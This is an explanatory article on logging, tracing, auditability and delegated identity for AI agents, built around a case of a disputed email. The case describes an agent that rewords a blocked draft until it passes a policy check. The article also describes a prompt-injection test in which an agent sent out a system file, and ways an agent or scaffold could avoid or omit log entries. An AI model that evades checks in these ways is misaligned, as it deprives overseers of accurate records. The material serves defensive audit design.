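# Transparency in AI agents: logging, documentation, auditable design and trust

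## What can be inspected in an AI agent, and who needs to inspect it

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, over several steps, with limited human involvement. Agents edit code, query databases, send emails and file expense claims, often while nobody is watching, so anyone who later wants to know what an agent did has to rely on records. These are a log of its actions, the text the model wrote while working, and documents describing how the agent works and what has changed in it. Transparency in AI agents is the practice of producing such records, protecting them and giving the right people access to them. Responsibility usually falls on the developer, which builds the model or the agent, and the deployer, which runs the agent and answers for its use, though one company may be both.

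A person who delegates a task usually knows less about how the work is going than whoever is doing it. Lawyers and economists call this the principal-agent problem, and *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies it to AI agents. For example, a user might tell an agent to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months from an investment of $100,000. The instruction doesn't specify which methods the agent may use, when it should report back, or whether it may pass work to other agents. Employers handle such gaps by monitoring staff and enforcing rules. Kolt doubts that these measures will work as well on AI agents, because they make decisions that nobody can interpret and operate at a speed and scale that human workers never reached.

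### The parts of an agent

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four parts: the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment it runs in. It calls each part "a potential point of oversight". "Harness" is the industry's current word for what researchers have called the scaffold, the software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tool calls and keeps its memory. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) uses "scaffolding" to define the term. Memory is whatever the scaffold stores and later feeds back to the model, and it lets an agent work on a task for longer than a single conversation allows.

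The division matters for inspection because the model is only one source of the agent's behaviour. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) observes that two agents built on the same system can have different tools and behave differently because of their prompts. Documenting only the model therefore leaves much of the agent undescribed. Inspection is harder still when an agent hands parts of its task to other agents, called sub-agents. Anthropic acknowledges that users can no longer follow such work as a single thread of actions, and Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that there was a lack of methods for detecting when an agent has created a sub-agent.

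*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the working cycle of one agent, OpenAI's programming assistant Codex CLI. The agent's scaffold first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a definition of every available tool, the rules on file and network access, a description of the folder the agent is working in, and the user's request. The scaffold sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a message to the user or a tool call, a structured request to run something outside the model. In Bolin's example, the user wants a diagram added to a project's README file, and the model returns a tool call for a command that prints the file. The call contains a tool name, arguments and an identifier. The scaffold runs the command, labels the output with the same identifier, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The cycle can repeat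 hundreds of times before the model produces a closing message.

In this arrangement, the model never accesses files or mail servers directly. Its requests pass through the scaffold, so the scaffold is a natural place to keep an activity log, a record that software outside the model makes as the actions happen. However, the scaffold gets no information about the work of tools on outside servers beyond what they return. In Codex, these tools also have to enforce their own restrictions, because the sandbox, which limits what commands can reach, covers only Codex's own command tool.

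An agent's closing message is weaker evidence than the log. A sentence such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for" is the model's own report, whereas the changed file is the actual product of the run. The prompt, which grows during the run, is not a dependable archive either. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted. Anyone who wants the full sequence of steps therefore needs a separate copy. The model's reasoning is returned as a readable summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

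### The disputed email

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a case that illustrates most of the practical difficulties. A company's agent reads customer records and drafts an email. An automated policy check blocks the draft. The agent rewrites it, an employee approves the new version, and the agent sends it. The next day the recipient complains that the email disclosed private data.

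Suppose the company's log has two accurate entries, one for the database query and one for the sent email. The log would look the same whether the message passed the check the first time or the agent reworded a forbidden message until it passed. An investigator needs records of the blocked attempt and the approval to tell which happened. Even a record of the approval doesn't show whether the employee saw the whole text or a one-line summary.

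Nian and colleagues argue that in most deployed systems nobody could say with confidence what happened in such a case, whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. They also expect the problem to persist as models improve, because many failures start in tools, outside services and human approvals, which better model training doesn't change.

The people with an interest in the email would bring different questions to the record.

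| Party | Question about the email | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| User (the employee on whose behalf the agent acted) | What did the agent send in my name, and did I ask for that? | The instruction, both drafts, the approval request |
| Deployer | Which control failed, and has the same thing happened in other runs? | Policy-check results and approvals across all runs |
| Developer | Did the fault lie in the model, the scaffold or a tool? | The exact prompt, the software versions, the tool outputs |
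| Auditor | Did the run comply with policy, and can I believe this log? | The full sequence of steps, the policy then in force, protection against later edits |
| Regulator | Who is legally responsible, and is this part of a wider pattern? | The identities of deployer and developer, comparable records from other cases |
| Injured third party (the person whose data the email disclosed) | What did the email reveal about me, to whom, and who will put it right? | The disclosed data, the list of recipients, a named contact |

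Their access is very unequal. The deployer can see the agent's inputs and outputs by default, because it runs the system. Chan and colleagues point out that a tool provider, here perhaps the company behind the mail service, sees only what concerns its own service. The injured person normally sees nothing. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an imagined case in which a neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed on the floor while the care robot that should have called for help wanders about. Her family depends entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out what went wrong, and the manufacturer may be unable to tell.

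The parties can also want the same log for incompatible purposes. Winfield and colleagues explain that accident investigators try to find out what happened, why it happened and how to prevent a repeat. In aviation, they keep this work separate from any attempt to assign blame so that staff will speak openly. But a regulator considering a penalty, or a customer seeking compensation, needs the log to establish who was at fault.

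### Transparency, accountability and related terms

Writers on AI use several overlapping terms for what these people are asking for. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's risk management framework, defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. Chan and colleagues prefer "visibility", meaning information about who uses agents, where, how and why. They use "explainability" to mean whether anyone can understand why a system produced a particular output. NIST divides the terms slightly differently, using transparency for "what happened", explainability for "how" and a third term, interpretability, for "why". Under either set of definitions, the company could disclose everything its agent did with the email and still be unable to explain why the model produced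 that wording.

Observability comes from software engineering. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* describes it as the ability to understand a system, without knowing its inner workings, through the logs, metrics and traces it emits. (A trace is the linked set of log entries for one run.) Auditability is more demanding. An auditable system produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for someone to reconstruct an action, check it against rules and assign responsibility. Nian and colleagues break auditability into five questions for an auditor: what happened, in what context, whether the record is sufficient to decide compliance, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They judge that observability tools don't address the last two at all.

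Accountability needs people as well as evidence. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a paper on European Union governance, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, audit office or journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency alone is not enough, because information can be public without any particular forum scrutinising it. Nian and colleagues define accountability less strictly, as an auditor's ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility. Under their definition, the email case could end with an accurate finding that the policy check lacked a rule. Bovens's definition also requires that someone could face consequences for the omission. Because his actor is an individual or an organisation, that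 would have to be the employee or the company, not the software.

Trust is a person's expectation that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trustworthiness is a property of the system. NIST lists its components as validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy protection, and fairness. People can trust an unreliable system or distrust a reliable one. Their trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's actual reliability.

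### From flight recorders to agent logs

Engineers were building machines so that investigators could reconstruct their behaviour long before language models existed. Larger aircraft began to carry flight data recorders in 1958, and those on modern aircraft record more than 1,000 parameters, according to *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022). Road vehicles later began to carry event data recorders, and a standard for them was published in 2004.

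Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed fitting robots and autonomous systems with a black box that continuously records sensor readings and internal status. They argued that investigators would need it to find out why a robot caused an accident, and that robots were unlikely to win public trust without it. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) applied the proposal to robots with a built-in component for ethical reasoning, and proposed that the box record that component's internal states in the moments before an accident. It left for further research what else to record, how often, over what period, and how to keep the data private.

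The 2022 paper turned the proposal into a draft open standard. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot affect what the robot does. When the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest. The standard requires the name and contact details of a responsible person, but the field for the robot's decision and the reason for it is optional. Each record also has a checksum, calculated with a non-cryptographic function. This can detect accidental corruption, but someone who edited a record could calculate a new checksum to match.

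The same research programme has tested the ethical black box in staged accidents. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) describe one in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. A volunteer wearing a powered upper-body exoskeleton acted out an accident, and other volunteers investigated it using the logged data and interviews with the wearer and witnesses. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) includes the ethical black box among its design patterns for AI systems in general, not only robots, and proposes that it record the operator's behaviour as well as the system's.

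Chan and colleagues proposed three measures for agents that act through online services. Agent identifiers show other parties that an agent is involved in an interaction, or which agent it is. Real-time monitoring analyses activity as it happens, so that a deployer or tool provider can flag or stop it. Activity logs keep certain inputs and outputs for later investigation.

The policy check in the email case is a form of monitoring, and it worked on the first draft. Monitoring does not require storing anything. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging app that deletes a harmful message without keeping the chat. Monitoring can only catch problems that are recognisable at the time, so it suits clear rules, such as a limit on which tools an agent may use. The second draft got past both the check and the employee, and explaining how requires the log. Logs are also better for finding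 harm that accumulates slowly, such as bias in an agent that screens job applicants for years.

Chan and colleagues did not recommend adopting their scheme immediately, mainly because detailed records of an agent can amount to surveillance of its user. The scheme also relies on the deployer to attach identifiers, monitor the agent and keep logs. A person who downloads an agent and runs it on their own hardware bypasses the deployer.

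### The chain from records to trust

The argument for auditable design is that trust follows from a sequence of steps. Software records the agent's actions in a way that is believable even to someone who does not trust the organisation that keeps the record. Someone then reads the record, and someone answers for what it reveals.

In the email example, the first link is a log of the query, the blocked draft, the approval and the sending. The second is a safeguard that would reveal any change to the log after the complaint. An auditor then compares the log with the company's policy and finds, say, that the approval request left out the sensitive paragraph. The company has to explain this to the person whose data it disclosed, or to a regulator, and bear the cost of putting it right. Customers and staff who have seen the procedure work are then willing to let the agent keep handling such records.

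Most published versions of the argument cover only part of the sequence. NIST states that trustworthy AI depends on accountability and that accountability presupposes transparency. Nian and colleagues hold that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which they also call a foundation for trust. Winfield and Jirotka made a similar claim about robots and the public. These are all claims that the records are necessary for accountability or trust. A deployer that pays for logging hoping to win customers is relying on the converse, that trust will follow once the earlier steps are in place. NIST makes a limited claim of that kind when it says that transparency increases confidence in a system by promoting understanding.

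## Recording what the agent does

Developers can log an agent's actions at several points between the model and the outside world, and the log's contents depend heavily on which point they choose. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of agent logs and sorts the recording methods into two families, which few systems combine. Most systems record through code built into the agent or its scaffold. A smaller group intercepts traffic at a boundary the agent has to cross, such as a gateway in front of its tools or the operating system underneath it.

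### Where the recorder sits

Recording inside the agent gives the most detail about what led to an action. *AgentTrace* (2026), a framework for this kind of logging, wraps the agent's functions so that each call produces a structured entry. It distinguishes cognitive entries (the model's deliberation), operational entries (the functions that ran and what they returned) and contextual entries (exchanges with outside services and data stores). In the email example, such a log could hold both drafts and the customer records used to write them. But the developer has to choose which functions to wrap, and the log omits calls to any others.

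Since every tool call passes through the scaffold, a single logging hook there captures the name, arguments and result of each call, including calls that fail. The hook can't capture what a call sets off afterwards. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that one shell command is enough to escape this kind of logging. If the agent runs a script, the log shows a successful command, but not any programs the script started, files it rewrote or servers it contacted.

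A gateway is a separate service that stands between agents and their tools. It can serve many agents with different scaffolds, and can refuse calls as well as record them. Boyu Wang (2026) concedes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, that a gateway does not give a complete trace. Planning, document retrieval and tools that run on the agent's own machine do not pass through it. In the email example, the gateway would log the database query and the sent message, but it would log the blocked draft only if the policy check also ran at the gateway.

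AgentSight, a program by Zheng and colleagues, records an agent's activity at the operating-system level. It uses eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the Linux kernel. One probe reads the agent's exchanges with its model while the encryption library handles them as plain text. Another records new processes, opened files and network connections. AgentSight then matches the two streams by checking which process started which, whether an action followed a model response within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether file names or commands from the response reappear in the action.

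In one test, the researchers asked a programming agent to build a project whose README file led to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent obeyed them and sent a system file listing the machine's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second language model that read the result identified an attack. Recording slowed three programming tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%, or 2.9% on average, although the researchers ran each task only three times with the recorder and three times without. The probes cover only the machine they run on, so if an employee approves an email in a browser on another computer, they do not record the approval itself.

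### Actions that leave no entry

In all of these designs, an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry. If the email agent has access to a shell and knows the mail server's password, it can send a message directly, and the gateway's log will look normal. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder for agents that work for hours or days, and explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal. The system protects the events it receives but does not guarantee that every event reaches it.

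Cryptographic protection of the log doesn't solve this problem. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers injected 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that a scaffold keeps about itself. A hash chain, which exposes later changes to entries, flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the scaffold flagged all 28. When a scaffold leaves out an action, it chains and signs the remaining entries exactly as it would if the action had never happened, so there is no later change to find.

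The same paper points out that it is harder to show that an agent stayed within its permissions than to show that it exceeded them. An auditor can show a violation with one authentic log entry and a full list of the permissions granted. To show that there was no violation, the auditor also needs assurance that no action is missing from the log. A deployer accused of a violation usually has to show that there was none.

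The deployer therefore has to make the recorder hard to avoid. One way is to store the mail password only in the gateway, so the agent has no other route to the mail server. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. A verifier could then check that the gateway was a published, unmodified version instead of relying on the operator's word. They leave this to future work and note that a stolen signing key or a channel outside the protected area would still defeat it. A less ambitious check is to compare the agent's log with a list somebody else keeps, such as the mail provider's record of sent messages.

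### Traces and spans

Even a log that contains every action may not show how the actions relate. Wang and colleagues found that existing systems capture individual model and tool calls well, but preserve the links between different agents or components less consistently. Developers usually preserve these links with spans. A span is a record of one operation, with a name, a start time, an end time and other fields called attributes. It also includes the identifiers of the run and of the span that triggered it, so software can assemble all the spans of a run into a tree, called a trace.

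For the email, the top span would represent the agent's whole run. Separate spans below it would represent each request to the model, the database query and the sending of the email. If the agent hands work to another company's service, it has to pass along the run's identifier. Otherwise, the other company's spans form a separate tree that nobody can connect to the first.

The open-source project OpenTelemetry is trying to standardise the names in these records. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define one span for creating an agent and another for invoking it. The second has fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, the model that the software requested, the model that answered, and the amount of text processed. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* adds a span called `execute_tool` for each tool call. The only field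 this span must always include is the type of operation. It must also include an error type if the call fails, and the conventions recommend including the tool's name, description, type and call identifier.

The tool call's arguments and result are "opt-in" fields, as are the model's instructions, inputs and outputs. They stay empty unless someone switches them on. OpenTelemetry leaves them off by default because the content is sensitive and often large. For production systems that handle sensitive data, it recommends keeping the content in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference in the span.

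With the default settings, a trace of the email run would show that the agent used the email tool, when it did so and whether the call failed, but not the recipient or the text. There are also no standard fields in a tool call for the person who approved it or the result of a policy check. A deployer can add custom fields for both, but another company's software won't be able to interpret them.

The conventions are still changing. According to the database company Greptime (2026), releases up to version 1.41 changed how tool spans are named, added a span for whole workflows and split the agent span into two variants. The project moved the conventions into their own repository in June 2026, and Boyu Wang reports that it had made no official release there as of 21 August. Their status was still "Development". Software that already emits the fields of version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep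 doing so until its user opts into a newer version. Two agents can therefore both follow the conventions but use different names for the same thing, so an investigator comparing their logs has to know which version each one used. Wang and colleagues also warn that records with the same structure may not have the same meaning.

Many tracing systems also keep only a sample of traces, because traces take up a lot of space. The conventions specify which fields should be available when the software decides what to keep. A sample is enough for engineers to measure how slow an agent is, but it doesn't help an auditor investigate a particular email if the software discarded that run.

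### What an entry should contain

Bindschaedler and colleagues designed their log format for disputes rather than debugging. Each event has eight fields, which record an action from the model's proposal to its effects. The table fills them in with invented details for the email the agent eventually sent.

| Field | What it holds | Entry for the sent email |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed | The email tool, the recipient and the full second draft |
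| Policy evaluation | The checks that ran, their verdicts and the policy version | Private-data check, policy version 12, "allow" |
| Human approval | Who approved, what the request showed them, and when | The employee's identity, the request as displayed, 14:07 |
| Execution | The command that actually ran, with its exact parameters | The request that the tool sent to the mail server |
| Effects | The return value, change of state or error | The server's confirmation and message number |
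| Context provenance | The sources and earlier tool outputs used, and the environment | Fingerprints of the customer records, a reference to the query, "production" |
| Code provenance | Fingerprints of the agent's software, tool wrappers and add-ons | The versions running at 14:07 |
| Delegation provenance | The agent that requested the action, its own log entry and the authority it passed on | Empty, because no other agent was involved |

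The blocked first draft would have its own entry, with the verdict "deny" and nothing under execution. A reader could see the rewording by comparing the two entries. The approval field preserves the request itself, so it would show exactly what the employee saw. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that in real deployments this field should carry a cryptographic signature tying the approver to the specific action, because anyone with access to the software could type a name.

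Recording intent and execution separately helps when something goes wrong between them. If the model proposed one recipient and the mail server received another, the fault lies in the scaffold or the tool. The format leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers present reasoning in different forms.

"Intent" here means only the action that the model proposed, and none of the eight fields explicitly holds what the employee asked for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) has a similar list of fields but uses "invocation intent" for the task or instruction behind the action, so that a reader can connect the action to a purpose that a human approved. The user in the email case would need that instruction. The list also includes the permissions in force at the time of the call, which Wang and colleagues found in relatively few existing systems. The paper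 warns that links between an action and its sources take the most resources to store and search at scale.

Formats also differ in how much content they keep. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an individual proposal for an internet standard, makes the record of a human override optional. It stores a tool's parameters only as a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. If the company still has a copy of the email, it can use the hash to confirm that the copy is genuine, but nobody can recover a lost email from the hash.

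Bindschaedler and colleagues tested whether dividing log entries into separate fields helps an investigator. They planted failures in simulated agent logs and ran the same queries on a plain log and a structured one. One query looked for a particular policy check. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, of which one was correct, while a search of the relevant field in the structured log returned only the correct entry. Another query asked whether one agent had delegated a destructive action to another. The text search matched all 13 delegation events, of which one was correct, and the structured search again returned only the correct entry.

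These differences are large, but the test's design favoured the structured log. Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote both the incidents and the queries, and they compared the structured log with a text search of basic logs rather than with a mature audit product. A more specific search phrase might have removed many of the 79 matches. They caution against generalising the improvement. The delegation query is more persuasive than the other one because it requires following a link from one entry to another, which a text search can't do however it is worded.

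### The five dimensions of auditability

A deployer also needs a way to tell whether a log is good enough. Nian and colleagues turn their five questions for an auditor into five dimensions, each with two metrics.

| Dimension | First metric | Second metric |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Action coverage rate: the share of relevant actions that left at least one usable field | Record fidelity: the average share of necessary fields present, counting only actions in the log |
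| Lifecycle coverage | Lifecycle phase coverage: the share of the run's phases that the log reveals | Gap burden: the total length of the missing phases, in time or steps |
| Policy checkability | Structural policy decidability rate: the share of rules that the log can settle | Audit detection latency: the time between a violation and the moment the log can reveal it |
| Responsibility attribution | Attribution completeness: the share of relevant actions with a full chain back to whoever started them | Attribution chain depth: the average number of links recovered |
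| Evidence integrity | Integrity strength: four levels, from no protection to signed entries | Verification cost: the time needed to check the whole log |

The relevant actions are those a policy might cover, such as tool calls, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegations. Phases include retries, fallbacks and approval steps, which Nian and colleagues consider among the most neglected parts of existing traces. The metrics are paired because they measure different failures. A log that records every tool call but omits all the arguments has a coverage rate of 1 and a fidelity close to 0. Phase coverage of 0.9 could mean that the log lacks a phase of one step or a phase of 1,000 steps, and the gap burden shows which.

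This invented example uses the formulas in the paper's appendix. Suppose the email agent takes 20 relevant actions in a morning and 18 of them appear in the log. The action coverage rate is 18/20, or 0.90. Twelve of the 18 entries contain every field needed to reconstruct the action, and the other six contain half of them. Record fidelity is therefore (12 × 1 + 6 × 0.5) / 18 = 15/18, or about 0.83.

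The log contains enough information to determine whether the agent followed four of the company's five rules, which gives a decidability rate of 0.80. The fifth rule requires an employee other than the one who requested an email to approve it. The log records that an approval took place but not who gave it, so an auditor can't tell whether the agent's emails met the rule.

The two missing actions don't lower the fidelity score, because it averages only over actions in the log. Multiplying coverage by fidelity corrects for this and gives 0.75, the average share of necessary fields present in the log across all 20 actions.

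A rule can also count as decidable when the log leads the auditor to the wrong conclusion. Suppose another of the company's rules forbids the agent from contacting outside servers after it has read customer data, and one of the two actions missing from the log broke that rule. The 18 entries contain every field the rule needs, and none of them shows a violation, so the auditor concludes that the agent complied and the decidability rate stays at 0.80.

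Coverage is hard to measure outside a test. The formula divides by the number of relevant actions that actually took place, which the log alone can't supply. An experimenter who scripted the run knows this number, but an investigator has to get it from another source, such as the mail provider. Nian and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with phases. When an approval phase is missing from the log, their metric doesn't show whether it never happened or wasn't recorded. They suggest that the software may need to mark the beginning and end of each phase explicitly.

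The paper defines a run as auditable when seven of the ten metrics meet thresholds that the deployer has chosen. The other three (detection latency, chain depth and verification cost) measure how slow or laborious an audit would be. The paper gives no guidance on choosing the thresholds, so two companies could both call their agents auditable even if one accepts half the coverage that the other requires. A claim of auditability therefore means little unless the thresholds are reported with it.

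### Why one missing field can matter more than a million entries

The company's fifth rule is an example of a general result, Proposition 1 in Nian and colleagues' paper. Checking whether an agent followed a rule requires certain fields. If one of them is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule, no one can tell from the log whether the agent obeyed or broke it. This follows because deciding the rule requires the recovered fields, taken together, to include all the necessary ones.

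If the log has no field for the approver's identity, the fifth rule is undecidable no matter how many actions the log records. Any other rule that depends on the approver fails for the same reason, such as a requirement that approvers have completed privacy training or a limit on how many emails one person may approve in an hour. Nian and colleagues concede that this is not a deep result, but it means that a deployer should write its rules first and design the log to fit them, because later analysis cannot recover information that the software never captured and that left no other trace.

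The proposition assumes that a rule needs each field in its set. When a rule has two conditions, an auditor can sometimes prove that the agent broke one without knowing anything about the other.

It also covers only structural rules, which a program can check mechanically, such as "this tool requires prior approval". The complaint about the email concerns a different type of rule, that the agent should not disclose private information. Nian and colleagues place such rules outside their framework and list them as an open problem. The company could score 1.0 on decidability and still need a person to read the email and judge what it disclosed. That person needs a log that contains the email's text, which is the kind of content OpenTelemetry leaves out by default.

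### How strong the evidence is

Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six open-source projects, including the programming agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, as evidence that current agents are poorly prepared for audits. The scanner, Agent Audit, examines code without running it. It produced 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

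The paper uses these security findings as a proxy for auditability, because a system whose tools accept unchecked input is unlikely to produce trustworthy records of what those tools did. The proxy is reasonable but imperfect, since a project might have secure tools and no useful log, or insecure tools and a detailed one. The sample is also an odd guide to business software, as it includes Generative Agents, which simulates the inhabitants of a small town, and MLAgentBench, a benchmark.

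The count of 617 also calls for caution, since only 134 of the findings were in the program's highest confidence tier. When the group ran a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, automatic triage classified 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives. This shows that triage can greatly reduce a raw count, though the rate may not carry over to the six projects because most of the likely false positives reflected OpenClaw's deliberate decision to trust its extensions.

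Aegis is a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, scans the arguments for signs of risk, applies the deployer's rules and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human. It records the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive interceptions, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so a user wouldn't notice the delay. These figures exclude the time a held call spends waiting for a person.

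Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a curated test set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 harmless calls a day would have about 12 of them blocked or held by mistake. Real attackers would not limit themselves to the attacks in the test set. Aegis matters for logging because it shows that a single checkpoint can enforce rules and produce detailed records while adding little delay. However, those records identify only the direct caller, not the full chain of people and agents behind the call.

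Nian and colleagues or members of their group built all of these tools, and the paper acknowledges that independent replication would strengthen the case. They also did not fully audit any deployed agent. The figures support the claim that agents can be recorded in detail without excessive overhead, but it remains untested whether an auditor could use the resulting log to settle a real dispute.

### Are monitoring dashboards enough?

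Many companies already run monitoring products that display their agents' traces, error rates and costs. Nian and colleagues argue that these may not be enough, because a dashboard can show prompts and tool names but lack records of approvals, data categories and the caller's identity, as well as protection against later edits. They base their judgement that observability tools neglect responsibility and integrity on a single paper, a survey of 17 tools from 2024, and products have developed since then. Boyu Wang describes a TrueFoundry scaffold that emits an event for each approval.

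The objection is right about the technology. Nothing in the definition of a span prevents a deployer from using the same tracing software to produce something close to an audit trail. The deployer could do this by switching on the opt-in content fields, adding fields for the approver and the policy verdict, no longer discarding traces, and sending everything to storage that its own staff can't alter.

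However, the products' default settings were chosen for troubleshooting. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that observability tools are designed on the assumption that a cooperative operator produces the records, reads them and is free to change them. An engineer trying to find out why an agent is slow fits this assumption and has no reason to falsify the trace or to care which employee approved a particular email. If that email disclosed someone's private data, that person has to rely on records that belong to the company responsible, and those records may lack the text, the approver and the blocked draft. Recording these details takes more storage and leaves the company with a second copy of the disclosed data.

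## Tracing an action to those responsible

A log entry usually names the software that carried out an action, which may be several steps removed from whoever started the process. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which one agent gives a task to a second, which uses a third-party skill to call an outside service that returns sensitive data. (A skill is a package of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of work.) The log records the second agent's call, but not that the first agent started the task or that the second agent picked the skill during the run.

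Suppose the company in the email example reorganises its agent this way. An employee asks an assistant agent to tell a customer about a delayed order. The assistant hands the drafting to a sub-agent, which loads a customer-lookup skill written by another firm, and the skill queries an outside database service. The service returns the order and another customer's phone number, and the number ends up in the email. Each step missing from the record could mislead an investigator in a different way.

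| Missing link | What an investigator might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|
| Employee to assistant | The assistant contacted the customer without anyone asking |
| Assistant to sub-agent | The employee instructed the sub-agent directly, so the assistant's instructions don't matter |
| Sub-agent to skill | The sub-agent wrote the query itself, so the fault lies with its developer |
| Skill to database service | The model invented the phone number or already had it in its prompt |

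This run would score 0 on Nian and colleagues' attribution completeness metric if the log omitted the employee's instruction, even if it recorded every tool call.

They also distinguish who had permission to act from who caused the outcome. The employee gave permission for the email, but the phone number got into it because the lookup returned too much. Most available mechanisms help establish identity and permission, but are less useful for establishing cause.

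### When agents use a person's credentials

If the agent logs in as the employee, the mail server records her name against both the messages she typed and the messages the agent sent, and nobody can tell from that log alone which messages the agent sent. A similar problem arises when several agents share an API key, a password that software uses to reach a service. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, cites survey figures suggesting that this is common, with 45.6% of organisations running agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treating agents as separate identities.

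One remedy is an "on-behalf-of" token. The agent presents its own credential and the user's token to an authorisation server, which issues a new token that identifies the user in one field and the agent in another. The mail server can then log both.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, includes a sample token for an email assistant. The token identifies the agent's model, provider and running instance, the user who delegated the task, and the purpose. It is valid for 24 hours and allows the agent to read email, draft email and view a calendar, but not to send email. A mail service that enforced this token would therefore refuse to send the disputed message. The token identifies the agent in the "sub" field, where on-behalf-of tokens usually identify the user, so an investigator has to know which token format a log entry came from.

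Agent identifiers can also refer to different things. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the configured agent (with its instructions and tools), the running instance, and the authority delegated to it. One configuration may run as thousands of instances at once. To investigate the email, the company would need to identify the configuration to find out what instructions the agent had, and the instance to find the right log.

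Technology for identifying instances is the most mature. A system called SPIRE checks properties of a running program, such as its user account and the fingerprint of its software image, before giving it a short-lived certificate. Another program on the same machine can't simply request that certificate. However, the certificate doesn't cover the agent's prompt or its next action. An agent that obeys hidden instructions on a web page still has a valid certificate, and its actions will appear in the log under its correct name.

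### Signed delegation tokens

A digital signature lets anyone check who approved a piece of text and whether it has changed since. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and others verify it with the matching public key. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose using signatures to show that a particular person gave a particular agent a particular job.

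In their scheme, the employee first logs in to an identity provider, a service such as Google that confirms people's identities to other websites. She registers the agent there and then issues a delegation token. The agent has three tokens to show to an outside service:

- The user's ID token is the one that ordinary logins already use, and identifies the employee.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent, and can also describe its capabilities and limitations.
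- The delegation token refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do. It should include an expiry time or a way to check whether the employee has withdrawn it, and it can include an address for logging the agent's actions.

The employee signs the delegation token. Before granting access, the mail service checks her signature, confirms that the token matches the other two, and reads the limits.

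Those limits are hard to write well. "Email customers about their orders" is easy for the employee to say, but two systems could interpret it differently. Machine-readable rules are precise, but long and tedious to write for open-ended work. South and colleagues recommend having a language model translate the plain instruction into rules about specific resources, and having the employee correct and approve those rules. In the email example, a rule allowing the agent to read only order numbers and delivery dates would have kept it from reading the phone number, provided the database service enforced the rule. The employee might still miss a mistake in the translation, and South and colleagues warn that people who get too many approval requests start granting them without reading them.

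The scheme also poses a privacy risk, because the identity provider mediates each login and can learn over time which services a person's agents use. As an alternative, South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials, which a service can check without always relying on one central provider. These credentials need extra work to match the established system's support for functions such as withdrawing a token.

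Nian and colleagues object that delegation tokens cover only the moment of authorisation. A token might prove that the employee allowed the agent to email customers, but it would look the same whether the email was harmless or disclosed someone's phone number. Finding the cause of a disclosure still requires the log of the run.

### Passing authority from one agent to the next

When an agent delegates part of its task, it can pass on fewer permissions than it has but should never pass on more. Security engineers call this scope attenuation. If the assistant may read orders and draft emails, it can give the sub-agent permission only to read orders, and the sub-agent can't then give the skill access to phone numbers.

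OAuth, the protocol behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, handles a single step of delegation well. For longer chains, Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no production-ready standard let every service in the chain trace authority back to the original person. They say this is because no widely used token format contains a verifiable chain of delegation and services have no common vocabulary for permissions. For example, if the company calls a permission "read orders" and the database service calls one "basic customer access", software can't determine whether the second is wider than the first.

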